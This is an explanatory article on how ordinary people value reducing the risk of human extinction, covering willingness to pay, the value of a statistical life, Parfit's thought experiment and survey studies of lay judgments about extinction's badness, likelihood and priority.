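# How lay people value reducing the risk of human extinction or global catastrophe

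## What does it mean to value a lower chance of catastrophe?

Human extinction is the death of all humans. A global catastrophe kills or seriously harms a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who may recover. Researchers and governments discuss possible causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and advanced artificial intelligence. Protecting against them costs public money, and psychologists and economists have begun to ask what ordinary people think this protection is worth.

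The literature is small. The Oregon Research Institute called the scientific work on the subject "scanty" when it began its survey project *The End of the World* in May 2025. Most of what economists know about the value of safety comes from smaller, more familiar risks, such as accidents at work, so applying it to extinction is an inference.

Writers also define the subject differently. A US statute of December 2022, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. It defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back civilization worldwide, with no minimum number of deaths. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe, including extinction.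 They use "existential catastrophe" in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, for any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A permanent collapse of civilization would count, even if millions of people were still alive. A survey respondent who reads "existential risk" could reasonably have any of these meanings in mind.

### How bad, how likely, and what a cut is worth

People can judge separately how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how much it would be worth to lower its probability by a given amount. Someone who regards extinction as the worst event possible may still put it near the bottom of a list of national priorities because she thinks it will not happen for a million years, while someone who thinks it no worse than the deaths it involves may put it near the top because he expects a nuclear war. If a pollster asks them only how important it is to prevent extinction,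 their answers combine badness with likelihood, and probably with a guess about whether anyone can prevent it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, measures the three judgments in its title separately.

On the simplest account, the value of reducing a catastrophe's probability is the size of the reduction multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. Lowering the probability from 10% to 9% is then worth as much as lowering it from 2% to 1%, because both remove one percentage point, even though the first removes a tenth of the risk and the second removes half. The starting probability matters mainly because it limits how large the reduction can be. A one-in-a-million risk, for example, can't be reduced by a full percentage point. If a survey question offers only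 to "halve the risk", respondents have to assume a starting probability, and those who assume different ones are valuing reductions of different sizes.

### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up, usually in money, to obtain a stated benefit such as a lower risk. In *Analyzing Benefits* (2024), a chapter of its guidelines for economists, the US Environmental Protection Agency prefers it as a measure of what a policy achieves because it fully accounts for how people trade wealth against benefits. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) explains that money has no special importance here and represents everything else a person could have bought. Willingness to pay also depends on what a person can afford, so a rich person will usually pay more than a poor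 person who is just as keen to stay alive.

Economists can infer willingness to pay from behaviour, for instance from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command, or they can ask people directly. In contingent valuation, a survey describes a public project and asks whether, or how much, the respondent would pay for it. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes a common version in which respondents say whether they would vote for a change at a specified cost. The first known contingent valuation survey dates from 1963. The method became famous and contentious after economists used it to assess the damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. According to Johnston and colleagues, truthful answers depend partly on respondents believing that the survey may influence the decision and that they will have to pay if the project goes ahead.

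Economists convert what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death into the value of a statistical life by dividing the payment by the size of the cut. Suppose that 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The same calculation applies to the extra pay people receive for taking on risk. The economist W. Kip Viscusi told Marketplace (2019) that American workers earn about $1,000 a year more for accepting a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, which also implies a value of $10 million.

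The name "value of a statistical life" misleads people. "It's the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit," the economist Alan Krupnick says in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*. The EPA warns that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Each person in the example above has only judged $1,000 a fair price for a slightly lower risk of death, and doesn't need to have $10 million or to have put that price on a life.

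Governments use the figure to price safety rules. The central value in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a distribution the agency fitted to 26 estimates ranging from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. Twenty-one of the estimates come from labour markets and five from contingent valuation, and the newest dates from 1991. For international use, *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an American value of about 13.4 million international dollars (a unit that adjusts for local prices) and scales it by national income, which gives a global average of 3.76 million. The global average is lower because of that scaling, so it is not evidence that people outside America care less about dying.

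### The benchmark for judging answers

When people say how much they would pay to reduce a risk, economists need some way to tell whether the amount is a considered valuation or just a number that came to mind. The usual standard is that the amount should be nearly proportional to the reduction when the risks are small. Someone who would pay $1,000 for a cut of 1 in 10,000 should pay almost $2,000 for a cut of 2 in 10,000. The first amount can be of any size, so someone who cares little about the risk may pay $10 and then $20.

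The reasoning comes from the standard economic model of choice under risk, which Hammitt (2020) sets out in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*. A person with wealth *w* survives the year with probability *s*. Her utility, a numerical measure of well-being, is *u*ₐ(*w*) if she lives and *u*_d(*w*) if she dies, the latter being the satisfaction of leaving money to others. A prime marks the extra utility from one more dollar. The rate at which she will trade wealth for survival is then

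V = [*u*ₐ(*w*) − *u*_d(*w*)] / [*s* · *u*ₐ′(*w*) + (1 − *s*) · *u*_d′(*w*)]

The numerator is what she gains by living rather than dying. The denominator is the well-being she expects to lose by spending one more dollar. V is her value of a statistical life. Paying $1,000 out of $60,000 hardly changes her wealth, and a cut of 1 in 10,000 in her risk of death hardly changes her chance of survival, so V is nearly the same after the first cut as before it. She should therefore be willing to pay nearly as much for a second cut of the same size.

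Hammitt assumes that V is proportional to wealth and considers someone with $60,000, a value of a statistical life of $10 million and a 1% risk of dying within the year.

| Cut in risk of death | Most the person would pay | Payment divided by cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $4.9 million |

The same formula yields about $1,970 for a cut of 2 in 10,000, which is 1.98 times the payment for half that cut. For 2 in 1,000 it yields about $17,000, or 1.85 times the payment for 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100 the payment can no longer be proportional to the cut in risk, because strict proportion would require $100,000 from a person who has $60,000. Hammitt doubts that a household could pay even the $48,600 the formula yields, because American households with incomes of about $60,000 spend about $54,000 a year on housing,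 food and everything else.

*Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) traces the breakdown to two effects. First, each payment leaves less money for the next one. Second, people should pay more when their starting risk is high, because a person who will probably die has little reason to save money. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. In Russian roulette, for example, a rational player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one. The paper also distinguishes two tests of survey answers. People pass the weak test if they would pay more for a larger risk reduction, and the strong test if they would pay nearly in proportion to its size. Many surveys fail one or both.

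The model concerns a person's own death, but the same logic applies to extinction. If someone dislikes the prospect of extinction to a fixed degree, for whatever reason, then doubling the reduction in its probability doubles the expected harm she avoids. However, her willingness to pay should be roughly proportional to the reduction only when the reduction is small. A policy that lowered this year's chance of extinction by one percentage point would lower her own chance of dying by about 1 in 100, and the model predicts she would pay so much for this that proportionality no longer holds. A respondent who offers $20,000 for a one-point reduction and $30,000 for a two-point reduction may be running out of money, but a limited budget doesn't explain offers of $50 and $55.

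### Ratings, budgets, stated payments and games

Research on catastrophic risk draws on four kinds of evidence, and ratings of importance are the easiest to collect. Respondents rate on a scale how important it is to prevent extinction, or rank it among other public problems. Their answers show how they order their concerns and whether they take the subject seriously. But respondents don't have to give anything up when they answer, and they can rate every problem as very important. A rating of 6 out of 7 also can't be converted into dollars or percentage points of risk.

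When people divide a hypothetical budget, each dollar they give to asteroid defence is a dollar less for pandemic preparedness, so the division shows their relative priorities. If the researcher also states how much each dollar lowers each risk, the division shows how close people come to the best possible split. But the researcher sets the total and the money is not the respondent's own, so someone who gives 40% of the budget to preventing extinction may be unwilling to pay any more tax for it.

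Stated payments are in dollars, and researchers can offer different groups risk reductions of different sizes and apply the proportionality test. The main weakness of stated payments is hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a systematic review of 159 comparisons from 50 papers, found that hypothetical payments averaged 3.2 times actual ones. The ratio depends on which studies are included. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* (2018), the university release on Penn and Hu's *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), gives a lower ratio of two, based on 131 studies. In a 1979 experiment that Johnston and colleagues describe, goose hunters asked about 60% more for their permits when the sale was hypothetical than hunters accepted when the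 cash was real.

Exaggeration of this sort distorts how much people say they would pay more than it distorts how their payments vary with the size of the risk reduction. If people would really pay twice as much for a two-point cut as for a one-point cut, that ratio stays the same when everyone triples every figure. Stated payments are therefore a poor guide to the tax people would accept for protection against extinction, but a better guide to whether the size of the cut matters to them, as long as the exaggeration does not change with the size.

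Games with real money avoid the problem by tying participants' earnings to their choices. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants play 100 trials with an "extinction" risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and decide how to allocate resources to reduce it. Anyone who draws the extinction outcome loses their whole bonus so far. This game is a good test of how people handle repeated small chances of an irrecoverable loss, and the experimenter knows every probability. But no lives or future generations are at stake, so the game doesn't measure how bad people think human extinction would be.

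### Why extinction is hard to price

A worker considering a dangerous job has some idea of what the accidents look like and how often they happen, but nobody has experienced human extinction. Shulman and Thornley point out that there has never been a global catastrophe by their definition either, so the risk can't be estimated from a long-run frequency. A survey respondent has to imagine the outcome, accept a probability that experts disagree about, and then name a price, probably for the first time.

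Protection from catastrophe is also shared. The worker can buy safety for herself by taking a lower-paid job, but no one can buy asteroid deflection for themselves alone. If it works, it protects everyone, including those who paid nothing, so each person has a selfish reason to let others pay. Nations have the same incentive, and Shulman and Thornley note that a programme too expensive for the United States alone could be worth funding for a coalition that split the cost. Sharing also makes survey answers harder to interpret. A respondent's $50 may be for her own survival, her children's, that of strangers abroad or that of people not yet born, and the total does not show how much is for each.

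There is no market where economists can observe people buying a lower chance of extinction. They therefore can't check survey answers against behavior, as they can when they compare what hunters say about goose permits with what hunters do. According to Johnston and colleagues, surveys are the only known way to estimate the value of many public goods.

One way around this is to use the value of a statistical life, as Shulman and Thornley do to calculate what lowering the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would be worth to Americans. That value covers only people's own deaths, and American estimates of it come mostly from risks at work. The EPA lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among eight dimensions that affect how people perceive a risk, and cautions that applying a value from one category of risk to another may introduce bias. Hammitt thinks the value is plausibly higher for risks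 that are dreaded, catastrophic or ambiguous, though he finds only weak evidence on how much higher. His model gives another reason to expect a higher value for extinction risks, because extinction would leave no heirs to benefit from a person's money, as they do after an ordinary death.

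## Do people think human extinction is uniquely bad?

The value of a statistical life covers only people's own deaths, so it leaves out the loss of everyone who might have lived after them. A thought experiment in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) can show whether people count that loss. It compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

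Parfit assumed that the death of 99% of people would be worse than peace, and the death of everyone worse still, and asked which difference is greater. In the first, nearly everyone dies. In the second, the remaining 1% die too, and no later generations exist. Parfit thought most people would consider the first difference greater, but he believed the second was "very much greater".

Derek Parfit reasoned from how much time humanity may have left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If a billion years of history were a day, the first 5,000 years would last about 0.4 seconds. Humanity might still have the rest of that history after a war that 1% of people survived, but not after a war that killed everyone.

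Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would count the loss of all the happiness that future people would have had. Others, who care little about that sum and more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, would say that the highest achievements are still to come. So a person can share Parfit's conclusion without believing that adding another happy person always makes the world better.

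### From thought experiment to survey

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) were the first to test Parfit's prediction, when they put a version of his question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They began by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 (78%) said it would. When asked how strongly extinction needs to be prevented, participants gave an average answer of 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

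*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* added a neutral option, "neither good nor bad", and got somewhat lower figures. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, as did 70% in a Chinese sample. Between 21% and 27% chose the neutral option, and 7% to 9% said extinction would be good. So most people think extinction would be bad, but Parfit's question is whether they think it would be much worse than a catastrophe that a minority survives.

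Schubert and his co-authors changed Parfit's wording in three ways. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, so that participants would find humanity's recovery plausible. This last change probably raised the share of people who sided with Parfit, because it makes the survivors' future more believable and because going from the middle outcome to extinction now kills another 20% of humanity instead of 1%.

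Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. The researchers then asked only those who ranked no catastrophe as best and 100% dead as worst whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and 100% dead. They classed anyone who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The British sample had 1,251 participants, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, and the American sample had 855. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the question.

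| Version | What participants read | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) |
| Zebras | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) |
| Sterilization | A catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) |
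| Long-term prompt | The control text, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) |
| Utopia | The control text, with a very long and very good future unless everyone dies | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) |

In the control condition, about four in five people thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was greater than the step from 80% dead to extinction, as Parfit expected.

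The researchers used the zebra and sterilization versions to test whether sympathy for the victims explains why more people don't find extinction uniquely bad. They expected people to feel less for dying zebras than for dying humans, and less about infertility than about death, and so to focus more on the loss of the species. In Britain, both versions roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In America, the zebra version clearly raised that share, but the sterilization version did not differ significantly from the control (P = 0.059).

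Neither version isolates sympathy well. Conservation campaigns have made people used to thinking of wild animals as species, so people may value zebras differently from humans, rather than just feel less sympathy for them. Universal infertility would also harm people already alive, because they would grow old with no younger generation to look after them. Someone who cares only about the living could therefore see the step from 80% to 100% sterile as the greater harm.

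Participants who saw the long-term prompt were asked to remember the consequences of each outcome for humanity. They were told that humanity could go on to a long future even after a catastrophe that killed many people, but would have no future if everyone died. Participants who saw the utopia version were told that humanity would reach a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression, even after losing 80% of its people. They were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever.

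The team gave the control and utopia versions to two more groups. Among University of Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version (24 of 65) and 77% in the utopia version (63 of 82). The other group was 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, recruited through the effective altruism movement's newsletter and related social media groups. In this group, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 35 of 37 in the utopia version.

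The researchers treat this last result as a check that the question measures something real, because people's answers correlate with how they spend their effort. That seems fair, but many of these participants had probably encountered Parfit's argument before, so we can't tell from their answers whether this judgment led them to the cause or they learned it there.

### More than twice as bad

The two-stage question asks people to make an unfamiliar comparison between two differences in badness. If no catastrophe counts as zero, the difference between near-extinction and extinction is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction only if extinction is more than twice as bad as near-extinction. Respondents who only count deaths would consider extinction 1.25 times as bad, because it kills 100% of people rather than 80%. They would therefore answer as the majority did,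 consistently with their own standard.

The majority also includes people who think losing humanity's future would be very bad. For extinction to be twice as bad as the loss of 80% of humanity, losing the future must be as bad as the deaths of another 60%, or 4.8 billion of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Someone who thinks it would be as bad as 4 billion deaths therefore gives the same answer as someone who doesn't care about the future at all.

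The measure is just as coarse for people who find extinction uniquely bad. It groups someone who thinks extinction is 2.1 times as bad as near-extinction with a philosopher who thinks it is a million times as bad. Schubert and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could hold at least 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million for each person now living. The answers of the 77% in the British utopia version show only that they put the ratio above two. The size of the ratio matters a great deal when deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, but the study didn't measure it.

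Doubts about recovery complicate the answers further. The control version did not say whether the surviving 20% would rebuild. Let the deaths of 1% of humanity count as one unit of badness, let *L* be the badness of losing the whole future, and let *r* be the chance that humanity recovers after 80% die. If a failure to recover loses as much as extinction does, then

- the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction costs 80 + (1 − *r*)*L*
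- the step from near-extinction to extinction costs 20 + *rL*

Extinction is uniquely bad when (2*r* − 1)*L* is greater than 60. If recovery is certain, *L* has to exceed 60. If the chance of recovery is 75%, *L* has to exceed 120, so the lost future must be worse than the deaths of everyone alive. If the chance is 50% or lower, no value of *L* is large enough. A respondent who thinks civilization would probably never recover from losing 80% of people should therefore choose the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction, however much she cares about future generations.

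*Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* (Schubert 2018), a talk about the experiments, lists this kind of doubt as one possible explanation for the majority answer. The utopia version removed that doubt by stipulating recovery, but it also made the future longer and better, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

The researchers also excluded everyone who gave an unexpected ranking, which was 17% of the British control group, 12% of the American one and 34% of the students. When an audience member asked about them, Schubert replied that online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand, and that he wouldn't read much into them. But some of these people may have had a reason for their ranking. Someone who thinks life after such a catastrophe would be miserable could rank 100% dead above 80% dead, and that person doesn't find extinction uniquely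 bad.

Excluding these people doesn't change the main result for the public. Even if every excluded person in the control groups had found extinction uniquely bad, the share would have risen only to 37% in Britain and 29% in America. Among the students it would have reached 59%, so it is less certain that most of them, like most of the public, don't find extinction uniquely bad. The exclusions could also have distorted the comparison between versions, because the long-term prompt may have changed how people ranked the outcomes. But the prompt still has an effect when everyone who read each version is counted. In Britain, 39% found extinction uniquely bad with the prompt and 19% without it. In America, the shares were 33% and 16%.

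### Do people overlook the long run?

Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what would happen afterwards. They doubt that the control group's answers were well considered, and suggest that people might come to agree that extinction is uniquely bad if they thought more carefully. Matthew Warren, then editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, went a little further in his article on the study, writing that the results suggest cognitive biases influenced people's answers.

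The long-term prompt provides the study's best evidence that many participants hadn't otherwise considered the long run. It contained nothing they couldn't have worked out for themselves, so it should have made no difference to anyone already thinking about the long run. Yet it raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in America.

The prompt may also have influenced people's answers. Participants were instructed in bold type to keep one consideration in mind, and the prompt ended with the statement that extinction would leave no future for humanity. They could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. No version reminded people to think about the victims. Asked after the 2018 talk whether the team had considered emphasizing suffering, Schubert said they hadn't. Without such a version, it is hard to tell whether people had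 overlooked the long run or would give more weight to anything a survey put in bold.

If the prompt did work as intended and moved nobody in the opposite direction, it changed the minds of about a third of the British participants who would otherwise have sided with the majority, and about a quarter of the Americans. The rest had just read that extinction means no future, and they still thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying was greater than the difference between 80% dying and extinction. Some of them no doubt skimmed the text, but forgetting about the future is a poor explanation for the others' answers.

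People also seem to think about the future without a reminder. In the initial study of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a fairly strong correlation, *r* = 0.51). *Lay beliefs* asked Americans to rate a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. They most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying, and the first two of these concern more than the victims. The list may itself have acted as a reminder, but people who recognize these reasons so readily probably don't find them strange, and many may judge that the deaths of 80% of humanity outweigh them.

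The utopia version is weaker evidence of neglect than its large effect suggests, because it gave participants new facts. Someone who expected the future to be about as good as the present could change her answer when told it would be a utopia, without having overlooked anything before. In the 2018 talk, Schubert called the text a very strong manipulation and said it was not obvious that a milder one would persuade as many people.

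He also suggested that pessimism about the future may be a key reason why people don't consider extinction more important. He welcomed this possibility because information can change a factual belief more easily than a moral conviction. He mentioned an earlier study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. In the published data, however, the 183 Americans expected it to be slightly better, with an average of 4.5 on a scale where 4 means about as good as the present world.

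People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether someone resists the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The paper calls this finding suggestive. The link is statistically significant in both national samples but weak, with reported odds ratios of 1.2 for the Americans and 1.6 for the British. The 1.6 looks like a misprint for 1.16, which is what the coefficient printed beside it implies. The correlation also doesn't show that reflection changes people's minds, because people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways.

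In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concludes more modestly that lay views about the badness of extinction may be relatively unstable, because the question is hard and most people haven't thought much about it. This fits the results better than the claim that people are making an error. In the British sample, the share who found extinction uniquely bad ranged from 23% to 77% depending on a few sentences of text, so a pollster could report a large majority on either side.

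### Or do they care only about people who will exist anyway?

The majority answer may instead reflect the person-affecting view, defended by many philosophers, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the underlying idea: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Extinction prevents future people from being born, but someone who is never born doesn't suffer or miss anything. On this view, going from 80% dead to 100% dead adds the deaths of the last 20% and little else, so it is clearly the smaller of the two steps.

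Parfit rejected this view. In a later talk, he considered a cheap policy that would greatly lower the quality of life in the distant future and kill many people living then. The policy would also change who meets whom and which children are born, so its victims would never have existed under the more expensive alternative. The policy is therefore not worse for any of them. A narrow person-affecting principle implies that choosing the cheap policy isn't wrong, which Parfit thought was clearly false.

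A defender can accept the example and still disagree about extinction, because the cheap policy leaves people who suffer, whoever they turn out to be, while extinction leaves nobody. Someone can consistently want whoever lives in 2500 to live well without minding whether anyone is alive then.

This distinction limits what general surveys about the future can show. *Responsibility to future generations*, which draws on four surveys covering 34 countries, finds that people care about the welfare of future generations even if this requires some sacrifice in the present. Those surveys are about how well future people will live, assuming that there will be some.

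Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) addressed the philosophical issue more directly in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* They surveyed 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon*, half of whom had a graduate degree, about ways of preventing birth defects caused by the Zika virus. Mosquito control protects children who will be born anyway, whereas contraception lets women delay pregnancy, so that different, healthier children are born later. Most respondents preferred mosquito control, but 66% of those who did said the difference in who would be born had not influenced them. Most respondents also said, when given one of Parfit's thought experiments, that it would be wrong to lower future people's quality of life even though no particular person would be worse off. The strict person-affecting view therefore seems unpopular among these readers, at least for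 choices about which people will exist.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested Narveson's slogan directly. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and to say whether adding one extremely happy person would make it better or worse. On a scale where 4 means equally good and 7 means much better, the average answer was 5.1. For adding an extremely unhappy person, the average was 3.1, about as far below the midpoint as the first answer was above it.

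In a second study, 369 Americans rated how adding one extremely happy person would affect worlds with different starting populations. On average, they thought it would improve an empty world more (5.6) than a world with 10 billion people (4.7). If most people were neutral about creating happy people, both averages would be close to 4. Lay people therefore reject, on average, the premise that creating happy people is neutral, which the person-affecting explanation needs.

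The averages are still consistent with that explanation. A sizeable minority could have answered 4 even though the mean was 5.1, and that question was about an imaginary new person with the highest possible happiness. When Schubert's team asked their 183 Americans whether adding an ordinarily happy person makes the world better, the average answer was only 4.5.

The ratings also don't show how people weigh a new life against a death. Suppose someone thinks that creating a happy life is good, but that a death is 100 times as bad as a new life is good. She would then think that losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths if that future would have contained more than 480 billion happy lives. That is 60 times the present population, a total that a world of today's size would reach in less than 5,000 years if people lived to 80. Parfit reckoned that humanity may have a billion years, so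 even someone who gives new lives this little weight should find extinction uniquely bad if she expects a long future and adds up the lives in it.

Many people probably don't add up the value of happy lives. Caviola and colleagues also asked which of two happy civilizations was better when one had ten times the population of the other. According to *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering's account of the study, participants generally preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but the preference weakened as the populations grew towards billions. If people value each extra life less as the population grows, they can think every new happy life is good and still not see the loss of trillions of them as worse than the deaths of most people alive.

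The utopia version gives a rough idea of how many people firmly hold the person-affecting view. It guarantees recovery and an excellent future, so nobody who gives much weight to future people should think the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is greater than the step from 80% dead to extinction. Yet 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans did. Some of them may have disbelieved the guarantee or misread the question, so these figures are probably upper limits. About a fifth of the control groups found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The remaining half or so seem to have no fixed view.

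A small initial survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities also suggests that both values and beliefs play a part. The organization's *Longtermism summary* finds that putting present people first and believing that we have little ability to influence the long-term future both help predict a weaker preference for benefiting it. These two attitudes often go together, so it is difficult to tell how much each one matters.

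### A longer but smaller humanity

All this assumes that the future matters because of the people in it. But someone might want humanity to continue for its own sake, as people want a language or a family line to survive. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between a future with a million people alive at a time for 300,000 years and one with a billion people alive at a time for 300 years. Both futures contain 300 billion years of life and the same total happiness.

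Participants preferred the longer, smaller future. Someone who cared only about total happiness would have been indifferent, so Coleman and colleagues infer that people also value humanity's continued existence. The researchers planned a follow-up to test whether people find more meaning in their own lives when they know humanity will last.

The result deserves only modest weight because it comes from an undated conference abstract that doesn't report the number of participants or the share who preferred the longer future. Other assumptions could also explain the preference. A humanity that ends in 300 years has only about ten generations left, and respondents may have pictured the last generation dying in a disaster. Some may have assumed that a billion people would damage the planet more than a million would, even though the question held happiness constant.

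If the preference is real, it gives people a reason to find extinction uniquely bad that doesn't depend on counting future lives. It is also compatible with the majority answer to Parfit's question, because neither of Coleman's futures requires anyone now alive to die, so people can favour the longer one without sacrificing anyone. In the control version of Parfit's question, respondents have to weigh humanity's continuation against billions of deaths, and most give the deaths more weight.

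### Replications and other countries

The American sample was a replication of the British one, and Schubert and colleagues mention five supplementary studies that support their findings. There is no known direct replication by another team from 2020 to 2026. All the published samples are British or American, and most consist of online survey volunteers, who may not resemble the wider public. Results for the sterilization version differed considerably even between these two similar countries (47% and 29%).

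The closest thing to a cross-cultural test is in *Lay beliefs*, which surveyed 143 people in China in February 2023. The share who called extinction bad was almost the same as in America. But the researchers did not ask them to compare extinction with a catastrophe that leaves survivors, so we don't know whether people in China would find extinction uniquely bad.

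## How likely do people think extinction is, and how high do they rank preventing it?

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin ran five online studies to find out how likely people think extinction is and how much priority they give to preventing it.

| Study | Date and sample | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
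| 1a | July 2022, 185 Americans | Estimated the chance of extinction in the next 100 years and said how high it would have to be for prevention to be society's very highest priority |
| 1b | February 2023, 143 people in China | Answered the same two questions in Mandarin, about "this century" |
| 2 | March 2024, 251 Americans | Estimated the chance and ranked prevention among eight public issues |
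| 3 | January 2023, 1,000 Americans | Gave a threshold for top priority, some of them after a similar question about a city of a million people |
| 4 | March 2023, 568 Americans | Gave an estimate, a threshold and their priorities, some of them after a short course in expected value |

### The 5% estimate and the 30% threshold

In Studies 1a and 2, the median American put the chance of extinction at 5%. The averages were much higher (20% and 15%) because a minority gave very high estimates. The median in China was 15%, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. About three quarters of each sample thought the chance was at least 1%.

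The median American in Study 1a said the chance of human extinction would have to be 30% before preventing it became the very highest priority of governments and society. In China the median was 40%. Most people (71% in America, 64% in China) set a threshold above their own estimate of the chance, so by their own numbers extinction isn't likely enough for preventing it to come first.

Experts don't seem to think extinction is much more likely than the public does. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate for this century was 6%. They add that many experts would make prevention a top priority at probabilities far below 30%, so experts and the public mainly disagree about how high a priority prevention should be at a given probability.

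The threshold gives a rough idea of the weight people assign to extinction. Suppose society has to choose where to direct some effort. Let *H* be the good it would do if spent on the leading rival issue, such as health care. Let *B* be the badness of extinction, *p* its probability and *f* the fraction of that probability the effort would remove. If the value of prevention is the reduction in probability times the badness, prevention draws level with health care when

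*p* · *f* · *B* = *H*

At a threshold of 30%, *B* equals *H* divided by 0.3*f*. If the effort could remove the whole risk, extinction would count as only 3.3 times as bad as the harm the effort could prevent through health care. If it could remove a tenth of the risk, the figure would be 33 times, which is still low. Someone who counts only the deaths of 8 billion people, and thinks the effort could remove a tenth of the risk, should set her threshold at 30% only if the same effort would save 240 million lives through health care.

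A 30% threshold could make sense to people who think effort hardly changes the risk. In Study 1a, 92% said humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk "at least slightly". In Study 4, 67% agreed to some extent that society could "meaningfully" reduce it this century. These answers don't give a value for *f*, since someone who thinks society could remove only a thousandth of the risk might agree with both statements.

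The threshold also shows that people are somewhat sensitive to probability. A respondent who thought any chance of extinction should come before everything else would have answered close to 0%, and one who thought nothing could displace health care would have answered 100%. The median respondent said that a 30% risk would justify a priority that a 5% risk does not. However, the question strongly suggested that probability should matter, because it asked for the number at which people would change their minds. It was also about the level of risk rather than the size of a reduction, and people who want more done about likelier dangers may still value a large cut in risk about as much as a small one.

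Among people who weren't asked for a threshold, the link between how likely they think extinction is and how high they rank preventing it is weak. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a July 2018 survey of 395 Americans by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked how likely extinction is and how high a priority preventing it should be for the government. The correlation was about 0.18, so differences in estimated likelihood accounted for about 3% of the variation in priority.

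### Does 5% mean 5%?

The 2018 survey also found a median estimate of 5% for the next 100 years, compared with 1% for the next 50 and 20% for the next 500. A constant risk of 5% per century adds up to 23% over five centuries, so the two longer forecasts are roughly consistent. The 50-year forecast is too low to match a constant risk, because it leaves about four fifths of the century's risk for the second half. Rounding may explain this, since participants typed in a percentage, and 34% typed 0 for the next 50 years while only 5% typed a number between 0 and 1.

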